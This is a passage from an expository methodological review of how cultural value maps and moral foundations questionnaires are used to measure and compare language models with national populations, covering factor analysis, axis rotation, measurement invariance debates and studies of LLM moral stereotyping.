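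These rules can give different numbers of axes. *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* analyzed how often people in European countries gave priority to each of Schwartz's values. The eigenvalue rule gave three axes, while the scree plot suggested that two were enough, and those two explained 94.88 percent of the variance. That percentage can't be compared with the 71 percent for the Inglehart-Welzel map, because the analysis treated countries as the variables and values as the cases. In that setup, a few axes will explain nearly all the variance when countries rank values in much the same order.

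In Fog's data, the scree plot suggested three to five factors. The third, fourth and fifth accounted for 11, 6 and 6 percent of the variance, and including them would have raised the total from 49 to 72 percent. Fog kept only two because the additional factors showed no recognizable pattern and earlier work had failed to reproduce such factors across studies. Fog also suggests that some researchers may prefer two dimensions simply because they are easy to draw on paper.

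Other researchers have found different numbers of dimensions. Fog cites a 2010 reanalysis in which Li and Bond found that one factor suited Inglehart and Baker's data better than two. He also cites later work in which Inglehart himself reported a single factor with 81 percent of the cross-national variation in the most important variables. *Religiosity, neutrality, fairness, skepticism, and societal tranquility* derives the five dimensions in its title from the World Values Survey. The promax analysis of 68 countries produced nine. Welzel himself, writing with Beugelsdijk, later called Inglehart's concept of culture "dimensionally reductionist" in *Dimensions and Dynamics of National Culture* (2018), which combined it with Hofstede's.

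If a new axis is at right angles to the old ones and the old ones keep their scale, adding it moves some of the disagreement out of the residual and onto the map, so some map distances get longer and none get shorter. A developer who reports a small distance on two axes could therefore repeat the calculation on three, four and five to see how quickly the distance grows.

### Which way the axes point

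After choosing how many axes to keep, researchers can still rotate them. Suppose a model is one unit more secular and one unit more self-expressive than a country, so the distance between them on the map is √2, or about 1.41. If researchers rotate both axes by 45 degrees so that one runs along the line between the model and the country, the two differ by 1.41 units on that axis and by zero on the other. The distance is unchanged, but a report would now describe one larger disagreement instead of two moderate ones.

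Inglehart and Welzel's map uses varimax, a rotation that keeps the axes at right angles and tends to divide the variance more evenly between them. Fog prefers quartimax, which puts as much variance as possible on the first factor. Fog's first factor runs from poor and war-torn countries to the welfare states of northern Europe, and the second runs from East Asia to Latin America and some African countries. On the Inglehart-Welzel map, Fog's first factor would run diagonally from the lower left to the upper right, and most countries cluster around that line. Fog also warns that small changes in the choice of variables can produce radically different axes under varimax.

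In *Are Different Two-Dimensional Models of Culture Just a Matter of Different Rotations?* (2022), Kaasa and Minkov tested whether rival models differ only in how their axes are rotated. Using the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, they reproduced Inglehart's dimensions even after taking account of criticisms of his choice of items. They could then line up these dimensions with other published pairs by rotating the axes through various angles. They concluded that "there is no right or wrong placement of axes".

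Fog disagrees, at least for explaining cultural differences, because a factor that follows the main direction of economic development is easier to connect to a cause. Both positions seem right for their own purposes. Rotating the axes can make them easier to interpret, but it doesn't change the distances between points as long as both axes have the same scale.

Rotating the axes doesn't change the residual. If two rival value maps are rotations of the same plane, they leave out exactly the same answers, so a developer who checks a score on one against the other learns nothing new about those answers.

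Minkov and Kaasa (2024), in *Aligning Schwartz's model of culture with that of Minkov-Hofstede*, report that the validated dimensions of the best-known models converge on two axes, and that the Inglehart-Welzel version is "a rotated and flipped variant". Schwartz's prominent model is an exception, because it has no dimension for the contrast between East Asia on one side and Latin America and Africa on the other. His country groupings may resemble Inglehart and Welzel's, but their appeal to him for support is weaker because his axes omit one of the main differences between the groups.

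### The case from agreement between studies

Researchers who use the map with language models often defend it by pointing to this convergence. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) describes the two dimensions as extensively validated, with similar structures recurring over time and "across independent studies". The evidence it cites includes Fog's earlier work.

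The two axes are hard to dismiss as an accident of ten questions. Fog analyzed surveys of national culture and surveys of organizational culture separately. The two groups of studies asked different questions of different kinds of people, but both produced maps with the same broad geography. Two factors accounted for 54 percent of the variance in the national data and 40 percent in the organizational data. Inglehart and Oyserman (2004) also argue that individualism versus collectivism, which comes from another research tradition, measures the same dimension as survival versus self-expression.

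The studies are less independent than their number suggests, because many use the World Values Survey and because Fog's collection gives popular research topics extra weight. A quarter of the data in Fog's main dataset was also missing, and the analysis had to work around the gaps.

The recurring result is mainly the plane, and the axes can point in different directions within it. The evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that countries differ in two main ways than for the specific names Inglehart and Welzel gave their axes.

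Perhaps the best argument for discarding further factors is that they do not recur, which suggests that some of the residual is noise or a peculiarity of one questionnaire. But a disagreement can be real and lasting without forming an axis, because an axis requires many countries to vary together on several items. If one religious country has been relaxed about abortion for decades, that is a stable fact about its people, yet it will never produce a third factor. A chatbot that misses this fact will be wrong about something its users there care about.

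### Three ways to compute the axes

Studies of language models don't all mean the same thing by the Inglehart-Welzel axes. Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, and Nguyen and Ahmad both build on the method of Tao and colleagues, but the two teams fit their axes to different data. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, don't fit axes.

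| | How they weight the items | What they standardize by | Final scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Ahmad | principal components of the means of 88 countries | spread of country means | multiplied by 1.81 and 1.61 |
| Eren and colleagues | principal components of individual answers, with varimax | spread of individual answers | multiplied by 1.81 and 1.61 |
| Daryani and colleagues | equal weights within each axis | spread of individual answers | unchanged |

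Axes fitted to pooled respondents mix differences between countries with differences between people in the same country. Minkov, Vignoles, Welzel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology* that comparing societies and studying how culture shapes individual minds are distinct traditions with different principles and goals. In *Theory and Method* (2002), a critique of Inglehart, Haller uses national pride, one of the ten items, to show why the country and individual levels need separate treatment. None of the three teams subtracts each country's mean before fitting the axes, which would be necessary to isolate the pattern among people in the same country.

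The choice of spread changes how much each item counts. If 31 percent of an item's variance lies between countries, the standard deviation of its country means is 0.56 times that of individual answers. If 10 percent does, the ratio is 0.32. Dividing by the spread of country means instead of individual answers therefore magnifies the first item 1.8 times and the second 3.2 times. Even before any weights are applied, this considerably increases the influence of questions that barely separate countries relative to those that separate them sharply.

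Eren and colleagues and Nguyen and Ahmad then apply identical multipliers to scores computed differently. Nguyen and Ahmad also describe no rotation between extracting the principal components and rescaling them. Without one, their horizontal axis would follow the direction in which countries differ most, which on Fog's account is closer to the diagonal of the published map than to survival versus self-expression. Even so, they place GPT-4o at (3.66, 0.18), only 0.45 units from (3.35, 0.50), the average position that Tao and colleagues reported for GPT models. That is reassuring for this model, but it doesn't show that the two procedures agree elsewhere on the map.

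Daryani and colleagues chose equal weights so that they could apply the same calculation to survey answers and model answers. Fixed weights from a principal component analysis would also allow this, and Eren and colleagues use them that way. A better argument for equal weights is that they don't depend on which countries are in the sample.

Positions on the map depend on how one counts the items. Daryani and colleagues split the index of qualities to teach children into four separate components, so half of the eight components on the traditional/secular-rational axis are about raising children, whereas the index is usually one of five indicators. They also drop a component for any country where half or more of the respondents didn't answer it in some wave, which affects nine of their 40 countries. A country and the model's portrait of it still go through the same calculation, but the positions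 of different countries may be based on different questions.

Averaging also shrinks the scale. The weights on an eight-item average are 1/8 each, and their squares add up to 1/8 instead of 1, so distances along that axis are shorter than on an axis of unit length by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. For the five-item axis, the factor is √5, or about 2.2. On this map, countries are on average 0.40 units from the center. A gap of 0.45, which counts as a close match for GPT-4o in Nguyen and Ahmad's units, would be larger than that average distance.

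## Checking that the axes mean the same in every country

All three calculations apply one set of weights to everyone. An answer of 5 on abortion moves a person as far along the axis in Pakistan as in Sweden, which makes sense only if that answer is an equally good sign of the same outlook in both places. This condition is called measurement invariance. Researchers have tested it on scales from the World Values Survey, mostly with discouraging results. Defenders of the scales reply that the tests apply the wrong standard.

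### Same pattern, same loadings, same intercepts

The tests start from a simple model of how a person arrives at an answer:

answer = intercept + loading × position + remainder

The position is where the person stands on the axis. The loading is how far the answer moves when the position moves by one unit, and the intercept is the answer to expect from someone at position zero. The remainder is whatever is peculiar to that person and that question. Each item can have a different intercept and loading in each country. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy*, which introduces the subject to political scientists, describes three levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before:

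- **Same pattern (configural invariance):** the same items load strongly on the axis in every country. The items then appear to measure the same thing everywhere, but it is too early to compare any numbers.
- **Same loadings (metric invariance):** one unit on the axis is equally large in every country. Researchers can now compare relationships, such as how steeply the scores rise with education in each country.
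- **Same intercepts (scalar invariance):** the axis also has the same zero point in every country. Only at this level can researchers compare averages.

A country's point on a value map is a pair of averages, so map distance needs the third level.

Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, gives an example of what happens when intercepts differ. People in two countries are equally favorable to something, with a true average of 3.5 on a four-point agreement scale. In the first country people tend to pick the ends of the scale, which raises the observed average to 4. In the second they avoid the ends, which lowers it to 3. In the model, the intercept is half a point too high in the first country and half a point too low in the second. The observed averages are a full point apart, on a scale that spans only three points, although the two populations agree.

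Interviewing more people would not help, because everyone in the country shares the error. Sokolov chose response style as a clear example and notes that its measured differences between countries are often small. Inaccurate translations and differences in how interviewers conduct the survey can shift a whole country's answers in the same way.

To test for invariance, researchers usually fit the model to all countries at once, first with separate loadings and intercepts for each country, then with equal loadings, and finally with equal intercepts too. If the fit gets much worse at a step, that level of invariance fails. One common measure of fit is the comparative fit index, which is 1 for a perfect fit. By convention, a model should reach .90 or .95, and a drop of more than .01 between steps is a warning.

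### Tests on the World Values Survey

The same question arises for any questionnaire used in more than one country, including those for moral foundations. José Alemán and Dwayne Woods published the most direct test for the Inglehart-Welzel map in 2016. Using surveys from 1981 to 2014, they examined the map's two axes and two newer scales from Welzel, secular values and emancipative values. Sokolov reports that they found most of these scales were not comparable across countries, "except among a small number of Western post-industrial societies".

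Their evidence on emancipative values covered only four of the ten cultural zones into which Welzel divides the world, and three of those four were represented by a single country each. When they fitted one model to all 98 countries, it did not converge.

Sokolov extended the test to all ten zones. The Emancipative Values Index, a further development of the self-expression axis, is meant to show how much authority people claim over their own lives and how equally they grant it to others. It has four parts, with three items each:

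- **Autonomy:** children should learn independence and imagination, and obedience is not a priority.
- **Choice:** divorce, abortion and homosexuality are justifiable.
- **Equality:** men should not come before women in education, jobs or political leadership.
- **Voice:** free speech matters, and people should have more say in government and in their jobs and communities.

In the sixth wave (2010–2014), the index failed at the first level. Every zone had at least one item whose loading was below .30, negative or statistically indistinguishable from zero. Sokolov had to drop the free speech item in five zones to get a solution at all, and its loading was below .30 in two others. Patterns differed even among the richest Western zones, where Welzel and Inglehart expect the items to hang together best. Earlier waves led to the same conclusion.

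Choice did better, with strong loadings in all ten zones. Its fit index was 1.000 when loadings and intercepts could differ between zones, but this is uninformative because a single axis has enough free parameters to fit three items exactly. The index fell to .911 with equal loadings and to .557 with equal intercepts. By the strict test, choice therefore fails worst at equal intercepts, which are needed to compare averages.

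Sokolov next tried a Bayesian method that allows loadings and intercepts to differ slightly between groups. Choice passed this test across the ten zones, and across individual countries in four of the six waves. The sixth wave was borderline and the fourth failed. Fit improved when he removed the most unusual countries, all of them Muslim: Algeria, Bangladesh, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia from the fourth wave, and Bahrain, Jordan, Lebanon, Morocco, Pakistan and Palestine from the sixth. In most of these countries, opinions on divorce and abortion tend to go together, while opinions on homosexuality are less closely related to them. Sokolov's explanation is that Islamic law makes homosexual acts a crime but permits divorce and abortion in some circumstances.

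Sokolov allowed loadings and intercepts to differ slightly between countries, with 95 percent falling within about 0.44 of their average. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* cites later simulations in which accurate rankings required a variance no more than a fifth of what he allowed. Sokolov reports that his result mostly held under stricter settings, though how strict depended on the survey wave.

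The three choice items also don't match either axis of the Inglehart-Welzel map, which puts abortion and homosexuality on different axes and leaves out divorce. So the choice items' success is not evidence that either axis would pass.

Sokolov's results also suggest how much these problems could affect distances. He compared countries' raw averages on choice with averages adjusted for unequal loadings and intercepts. The two correlated at between .905 and .935 in the third, fifth and sixth waves, and at .817 in the fourth. At a correlation of .92, the two rankings would look much alike, but two countries with identical raw averages would still typically differ by about 0.55 standard deviations in their adjusted averages. The adjusted averages contain errors too, so this figure is only a rough guide to the scale of the problem.

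### Do the items reflect a value or define it?

In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, Welzel and Inglehart (2015) replied to Alemán and Woods by rejecting the standard they had used. They argued that a scale's items can fail to converge among individuals while the country averages still correlate strongly with other facts about countries, and that those correlations are the better test of validity.

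Welzel and Inglehart's case depends on the distinction between reflective and formative measurement. In reflective measurement, an underlying attitude causes the answers, so the items rise and fall together and one can replace another, like thermometers in the same room. In formative measurement, the items define the score and need not move together. A price index, for example, adds the cost of rent to the cost of food, even though rents sometimes rise while food gets cheaper. Invariance tests examine how items correlate, so Welzel and Inglehart consider them irrelevant to their indices, which they describe as formative.

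Instead, they judge an index by what it predicts. According to Sokolov's account of their article, their value scales explain 60 to 80 percent of the variance in dozens of indicators of development, cultural legacy and institutional performance across about 100 countries. They also report that choice and voice correlate at .22 among individuals but at .62 between countries, a difference they attribute to random error that averaging removes.

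The methodologist Maksim Rudnev, who had tried to run invariance tests on these values himself, objects in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* (2016) that a middling score is ambiguous if the items need not correlate. It could mean tolerance of homosexuality, a wish for independent children, or a moderate amount of both. He asks how having one of these attitudes could make up for lacking the other.

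Rudnev (2016) published Welzel's reply as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*. Its answer is "compositional substitutability". Two similar totals can come from "very different admixtures of single item scores", and Welzel regards the mixtures as equivalent if they produce the same outcomes.

Model B is an example of this because it matched the population's score while giving different answers on God, abortion, national pride and authority. Welzel's rule is reasonable for nations, since researchers can check whether two mixtures of values occur alongside equally democratic institutions. For a chatbot, the outcomes that matter include what it tells a user who asks about abortion. If model B's survey answers carry over to conversation, it would fail Welzel's test because its answer on abortion would differ from the population's despite the matching score.

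Sokolov doubts that the emancipative values index is formative. He expects that if the next survey left out one of its four parts, researchers could still estimate countries' scores from the other three and would get much the same correlations with other variables. That would make the parts interchangeable, as they should be in a reflective scale. Researchers could not do the same with a formative index, such as a price index, if they lost the data on rents.

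He also shows that a total score can predict an outcome well without revealing how each part contributes. Across 60 countries, choice and equality together account for 66.1 percent of the variance in an index of effective democracy, while all twelve items account for 68.5 percent, so the other two parts add little. In a simulation, he gave three correlated attitudes effects of .7, .3 and −.3 on an outcome. The sum of all the items still predicted the outcome, with a standardized effect of .445, but did not show that one attitude had a negative effect.

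Another of Sokolov's simulations is less persuasive. It started with two attitudes that correlated at about .25 among individuals. After he added correlated errors at the country level, the country averages correlated at .55, which resembles the jump that Welzel and Inglehart attribute to averaging. But he assigned people to countries at random, so the only true differences between countries came from sampling chance, and the added errors made up about 60 percent of the variance in the averages. Real countries differ far more than his random groups did. When he adjusted real data on choice, its correlation with willingness to fight for one's country shrank only from −.499 to −.443.

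### Is the failure an artifact?

In 2021 Welzel, Lennart Brunkert, Stefan Kruse and Inglehart argued that invariance tests fail as a matter of arithmetic when some countries' averages are close to the lowest or highest answer on the survey scale. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert restate the argument in *Against the Mainstream* (2023).

Suppose that in an invented country 1.4 percent of people answer 10 on homosexuality and everyone else answers 1, as could be true of Armenia. Half answer 10 on abortion and half answer 1. Even if everyone who accepts homosexuality also accepts abortion, the two items correlate at only .12. The loading would be weak in this country even though everyone understood both questions. Welzel and colleagues add that such failures do not affect how well the emancipative values index predicts other things.

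In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) object that there is too little theoretical argument for treating values as formative. They also note that factor analysis for ordered categories can handle averages near the end of a scale. These methods treat each answer as a coarse measurement of a continuous attitude. In the invented country, nobody accepts homosexuality but rejects abortion, so such a method would estimate a very strong link between the two attitudes.

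Sokolov used this type of estimator for the full index because nine of its twelve items have only a few ordered answers. The pattern of loadings still varied between zones, so the mathematical effects of closed scales are unlikely to explain the whole failure.

The third objection, made by Meuleman and colleagues, is that correlating an index with outside variables such as national income or democracy can't establish that its scores are comparable across countries, because the correlation already assumes they are.

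Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, take a position between the two sides. They agree that factor analysis can mislead when the data violate its assumptions, but they also argue that a scale can show all the expected correlations and still be biased. For example, suppose people in poor countries choose the ends of answer scales more often. Where tolerance is already low, this habit would push the scores lower. Tolerance would then correlate more strongly with income, and researchers might take that as confirmation of their theory. Fischer and colleagues support their argument with research into intelligence and response styles, two simulations and the choice index.

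In *Rethinking Measurement Equivalence in Comparative Political Research*, Zhirkov and Welzel (2024) report a Bayesian analysis of sexual emancipation. They find that differences between countries in how strongly the items correlate reflect little more than differences in how much people's answers vary. When a country's average is extreme, its answers vary little and the items' loadings are weak.

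This makes the failures at the first two levels less alarming. It is less reassuring about intercepts, because a translation can lower everyone's answer by half a point whatever the average is. A weak loading also limits what we can infer from a coordinate, regardless of its cause. If nearly everyone in a country gives the same answer on homosexuality, a person's answer is a poor guide to their other views.

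### What the dispute means for distances

Both sides are mostly arguing about whether researchers can use these indices to explain national outcomes such as democracy. Distance scores are more vulnerable to country-level errors, and *Comparability of Formative Measures in Cross-National Surveys* (Sokolov, 2021) explains why. If the error in each country's average is unrelated to anything else, it usually makes the index look like a weaker predictor than it is, so a strong relationship with democracy is, if anything, an underestimate. But the same error can change the order of the countries' averages and spreads them farther apart, increasing the average squared distance between countries by twice the variance of the error.

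By then Sokolov had moved closer to Welzel's view. He accepts that some scales are formative, such as one that adds up authoritarian misunderstandings of democracy. People may think democracy means that the army takes over when the government is incompetent, or that religious authorities interpret the laws, but there is no reason to expect people who make one of these mistakes to make the other. He also points out that a simple total assumes error-free answers, and the same scale and reference point in every country. A formative index therefore still needs equal intercepts, but they can't be checked in the usual way.

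If the axes are formative, they don't need to pass invariance tests, but we also can't infer that models near each other on the map give similar answers, which scoring by distance assumes. A coordinate on a reflective axis is a rough guide to the answers behind it, because one outlook produces them all, whereas a coordinate on a formative axis is only a total, which different sets of answers can produce.

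The map's axes have features of both formative and reflective measures. A principal component is a weighted sum of items, like a formative index. But its weights depend on how the items correlate, and names such as "self-expression values" suggest that a single outlook underlies the answers, as in a reflective measure.

### A language model as one more group

All these studies tested people, but the definitions also apply to a language model if it is treated as one more group to compare. The items may have different loadings and intercepts for the model than for people.

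A coordinate on the map means the same for a model as for people only if the model's answers are correlated in the same way as theirs. A model trained not to take sides might answer 5 on the importance of God, 5 on abortion and 5 on homosexuality, which would place it near the middle of the map. A country could have the same three averages because its people are moderately religious and moderately tolerant. Among those people, the more religious ones probably also reject abortion more often, so a person's position on the axis indicates several opinions at once. The model's answers all result from its training not to take sides, so its position reveals nothing about religion or tolerance.

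One set of answers from a model can't show whether the survey items are correlated in the same way as they are among people, because correlations require variation. A researcher could collect many sets, such as by testing many models or by asking one model to imitate different people, and then check whether the items that rise together among people also rise together in the models' answers. Imitation is the weaker test because a model may have learned from its training text that religious people tend to oppose abortion, and reproduce that link when it plays a religious person, even if the link is absent from the answers it gives as itself.

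Even if the pattern and the loadings matched, the intercepts might not. A model that avoids the ends of every scale would have the same problem as the second country in Sokolov's example. It could appear a full point away from people it agrees with, and a developer who trained it to close that gap would create a real disagreement.

Developers can't use the existing correlations between countries' values and outside measures to show that the axes are valid for a model. Self-expression values predict how democratic a country is, but a model has no political institutions. The equivalent evidence for a model would be that its coordinates predict what it writes when users ask for advice.

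## Using moral foundations as the axes

Moral foundations questionnaires have a separate set of items for each foundation, so a person, a country or a language model gets five or six coordinates instead of the two on the Inglehart-Welzel map. The extra axes can capture disagreements that a two-axis map misses, but only those covered by the theory's foundations.

### How the questionnaires turn answers into scores

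Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues published the first Moral Foundations Questionnaire in 2011. It has 30 items, six for each foundation (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity). For half of the items, people rate from 0 to 5 how relevant a consideration, such as unequal treatment, is to their judgments of right and wrong. For the other half, they rate how strongly they agree with a statement, for example that people should not do disgusting things even if no one is harmed. A person's score on a foundation is the average of their ratings on its six items.

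Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) replaced this questionnaire with a new one in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). They wrote 116 candidate items, tested them in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China, and kept 50. They then surveyed 3,902 people in 19 other countries and cut the list to 36 items, six for each of six foundations. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well).

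Six coordinates still leave out most of the detail in 36 answers. The purity items, for instance, cover chastity, virginity before marriage, foul language, natural medicines, unusual sexual fetishes and treating the body as a temple. Someone who admires chastity and swears freely can get the same purity score as someone who avoids swearing but doesn't admire chastity.

*Differences in the Moral Foundations* (2025) describes an alternative way to measure the foundations, the Moral Foundations Vignettes, in which people read a short description of a violation and rate how serious it is.

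### Individualizing and binding

Many researchers combine the foundations into two groups. Care and fairness are the "individualizing" foundations, which protect individuals from harm and unfair treatment. Loyalty, authority and purity are the "binding" foundations, which hold groups together. A patriotic atheist who doesn't care about chastity can have the same binding score as a devout pacifist who would refuse to fight for any country.

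The two groups describe American answers to the first questionnaire well. In data from 262,629 people, Atari and colleagues found that care and fairness were almost completely separate from the other three foundations. But in a sample of 515 Americans who took the revised questionnaire, care grouped with equality, while proportionality, the idea that people should get what they earn, grouped with loyalty, authority and purity. The old individualizing score had therefore included proportionality, which Americans tend to combine with the binding foundations.

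In 16 of the 19 other countries, the same analysis found only one group. Ireland and New Zealand had two groups much like those in the United States, and in Peru equality was grouped with purity. The analysis may have missed weaker divisions because it had only about 205 people per country, but its results are still a poor basis for using the two groups everywhere. Researchers still use the two groups with the revised questionnaire. For example, Wild, Fobi and Möhring surveyed trainee teachers in Ghana and treated all six scales as contributing to individualizing and binding orientations.

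### Do the answers form five factors?

Graham and colleagues compared their five-factor model with one- and two-factor models, and the five-factor model fit best. Their respondents were visitors to an academic website, YourMorals.org, who answered in English. Later studies in several countries also favored five factors, but Atari and colleagues report that the fit was well below the usual thresholds in all of them. In their own first sample, internal consistency was .66 for the care items and .64 for the fairness items, below the conventional minimum of .70.

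A 20-item version did worse with students in 27 countries. In each of the first nine countries analyzed, the model produced a correlation above 1 between at least one pair of foundations, which is impossible and suggests that the answers reflected fewer than five distinct factors. When the researchers pooled the nine countries and relaxed the model, only half the items loaded most strongly on their intended foundation. The questionnaire's short length and fixed item order may have contributed to these results.

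*The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* reports the opposite result for the short version in 30 societies. But the loadings differed between WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures, so their averages can't be compared. Atari and colleagues also object to sorting societies into only two blocs because this ignores differences among the countries in each.

Other researchers have proposed different structures. Atari and colleagues cite Harper and Rhodes (2021), who could not reproduce the five factors in a British study and suggested two, compassion and traditionalism. In *Remapping the foundations of morality*, Zakharin and Bates (2021) restructured the original questionnaire's model into a version that fits well. If they are right, some of the trouble comes from how researchers group the items, and the standard five scores may be sums of the wrong ones.

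The revised questionnaire has fit the data better. Atari and colleagues found a comparative fit index of .979 in a flexible model of the pooled data. The index fell to .896, just under the usual minimum of .90, when they treated the 19 countries as separate groups. Researchers have since reported an excellent fit for the six factors in Turkey.

Atari and colleagues also checked whether items had different intercepts in different countries. A common rule of thumb allows up to 25 percent of the intercepts to differ. The figure was 5.3 percent for care, 21.9 percent for equality, 24.6 percent for loyalty and 39.5 percent for purity. They advise caution when comparing countries on purity.

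### Two meanings of fairness

Suppose Ana thinks everyone should earn the same amount, and Ben thinks people who work harder should end up with more. On the revised questionnaire, Ana scores 5 on equality and 1 on proportionality, while Ben scores 1 and 5. If we averaged the two scales into a single fairness score, both would get a 3, and the distance between them on the map would be zero. On separate axes, they are √(4² + 4²) = 5.66 apart, the maximum possible on these two scales.

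A single item can hide this disagreement too. While developing the revised questionnaire, Atari and colleagues tried a statement that the first principle in making laws should be to ensure fair treatment for everyone. They could not clearly assign it to either equality or proportionality. Ana and Ben could both give it a 5 while thinking of different laws. Their distance on that item would be zero, so the original answers would not reveal the conflict, and researchers would have to ask a new question to find it.

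The old fairness score captured little of the variation in people's views on equality and proportionality. Atari and colleagues gave the old and new questionnaires to 1,410 people, most of them American. The old fairness score correlated at .33 with equality and .20 with proportionality, so it accounted for only 11 percent and 4 percent of their variance. Equality and proportionality were practically uncorrelated with each other (.02).

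Across the 19 countries, the correlation between equality and proportionality averaged .21 and ranged from −.04 in Belgium to .47 in the United Arab Emirates. At a correlation of r, averaging two standardized scores loses (1 − r)/2 of their combined variance. That is about 40 percent at the average correlation, 52 percent in Belgium and just over a quarter in the Emirates. People like Ana and Ben are therefore more common in Belgium. Equality and proportionality are not opposites, though, and many people score high on both.

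Equality and proportionality are associated with opposite political leanings. When Atari and colleagues used all six foundations to predict where people placed themselves on a ten-point scale from left to right, each extra point on equality went with a position 0.57 points further left, and each extra point on proportionality went with one 0.30 points further right. Merging the two into one score would partly cancel these effects.

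The split also changes comparisons between countries. Nigeria averages 2.90 on equality and 4.14 on proportionality, and Switzerland averages 3.27 and 3.84. A merged fairness score would put them 0.04 points apart, at 3.52 and 3.56. With equality and proportionality as separate axes, they are 0.48 apart, which is too large a gap for sampling error to explain.

Graham and colleagues had already written in 2011 that one of their moral "continents" might turn out to be two, like Eurasia. Liberty, honor and ownership are among the candidates for further foundations, but the current questionnaire has no scale for any of them.

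### What the scores predict

Defenders of the theory can point to how much the scores predict. Earlier studies linked scores on the first questionnaire to voting, charitable giving and vaccine hesitancy. In a 2012 study, they predicted people's positions on "culture war" issues even after the researchers accounted for ideology, age, gender and religious attendance. Welzel and Inglehart also defend their own indices by pointing to what they predict.

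Atari and colleagues compared how well the two questionnaires predicted 30 other measures, including empathy, religiosity and support for redistribution. The revised version explained an average of 37 percent of the variance, and the first version explained 30 percent. The improvement remained when they left out proportionality, so it did not come only from having an extra scale. They had also predicted 18 specific correlations and found 17 of them.

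The results are good evidence that the six scores measure something related to people's other attitudes. But almost all the outcomes were also questionnaire scores, and 82 percent of respondents were American. Some correlations are hard to explain by morality. Purity correlated at .43 with a psychopathy scale that includes the item "I enjoy manipulating other people's feelings." Perhaps some respondents chose high numbers throughout.

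Defenders also argue for having several foundations. Rival theories reduce all of morality to harm or to a single idea of fairness, but Atari and colleagues see no reason why humans should have only one kind of moral concern. Six scores are clearly better than one for comparing a model with a population, and the split between equality and proportionality shows how much one more axis can reveal.

### Estimating the morals of 48 countries

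In May 2026 the psychology news site PsyPost reported that language models misjudge moral values outside the West. The article, Dolan's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (2026), describes *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, a paper by Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (UMass Amherst, *Aliah Zewail Co-authors New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, 2026). Graham and Atari also helped create the revised questionnaire.

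The preprint's abstract gives a human sample of 93,198. Dolan reports the later figure of 90,802, as does *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, a conference abstract by Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026). The participants came from 48 countries and answered questions on all six foundations. The researchers weighted the answers to match each country's mix of ages and sexes.

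They then asked several GPT models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, how the average person in each country would answer the same questions. They asked each question ten times, which produced 103,680 responses. They ran similar tests on Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro. For each country, they calculated the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between the model's estimates and the human averages over the six foundations. This distance measures how well a model can describe a country's morals, not whether the model shares them.

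According to Dolan, the distances were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models overestimated overall moral concern in Western countries such as the United States and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to overestimate care and authority in the West, and they underestimated equality and purity in most countries.

To check for other explanations, the researchers surveyed 4,666 more people in nine countries where English is not the main language, using translated questions, and prompted the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated moral concern in non-Western populations. A different questionnaire, based on a theory of morality as cooperation and covering 63 countries, showed the same pattern.

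Using six dimensions prevents a model's underestimate of proportionality from offsetting its overestimate of equality. But errors within a foundation can still cancel. Because the 36 items are averaged into six scores, there are 30 independent ways to change the answers without changing the distance.

The distance can also depend heavily on whether people in a country generally choose high or low numbers. In the averages from Atari and colleagues' 19 countries, Egypt scores between 1.23 and 1.76 points higher than Japan on every foundation, for a distance of 3.58. If the gap were 1.45 points on all six, the distance would be 3.55. About 98 percent of the squared distance therefore comes from the difference in overall level rather than from which foundations each country favors.

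Egyptians may care more about all six foundations. They may also be readier to say that a statement describes them extremely well, and tests of measurement invariance cannot detect a habit that raises every answer equally. A model that didn't reproduce this habit would appear to underestimate Egyptians' moral concern. The second questionnaire cannot distinguish between these explanations if people use its scale in the same way. Subtracting each country's average over the six foundations and comparing what remains would help.

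The low estimates for purity need similar care, because Atari and colleagues advise against taking differences between countries on that foundation at face value. Dolan also cautions that people who answer online surveys may be more educated and more globally connected than their compatriots. The named GPT models are several generations old, so current models may make larger or smaller errors. Still, the general pattern appeared in different model families, languages and questionnaires, so a flaw in one survey is unlikely to explain the whole result.

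### Can one map recover the other?

If a position on the cultural map implied a particular set of moral foundations, a developer who moved a model to that position would also give it those foundations. In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) tested a related idea with invented people.

The study defined ten cultural variables from the World Values Survey, such as religiosity, national pride, happiness and social trust, with two to four levels each. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B wrote a character description for each of the 93,312 possible combinations, then answered the revised moral foundations questionnaire as each character.

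Greco and colleagues also estimated the moral scores without the questionnaire. They had another model, Gemini 3 Pro, rate from 1 to 5 how strongly each level of each variable is associated with each foundation. They then averaged the ratings for a character's ten levels to get six inferred scores, which differed substantially from the questionnaire scores in scale and trend.

Next, the researchers used a program to choose variables for each foundation separately. Starting with none, it repeatedly added the variable that most improved the prediction of the questionnaire scores. Over 50 runs, it consistently selected national pride alone for loyalty, religiosity alone for purity and materialism alone for proportionality. (Materialism here means putting economic and physical security ahead of freedom and participation.) The program also selected materialism for equality, five variables for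 authority and six for care.

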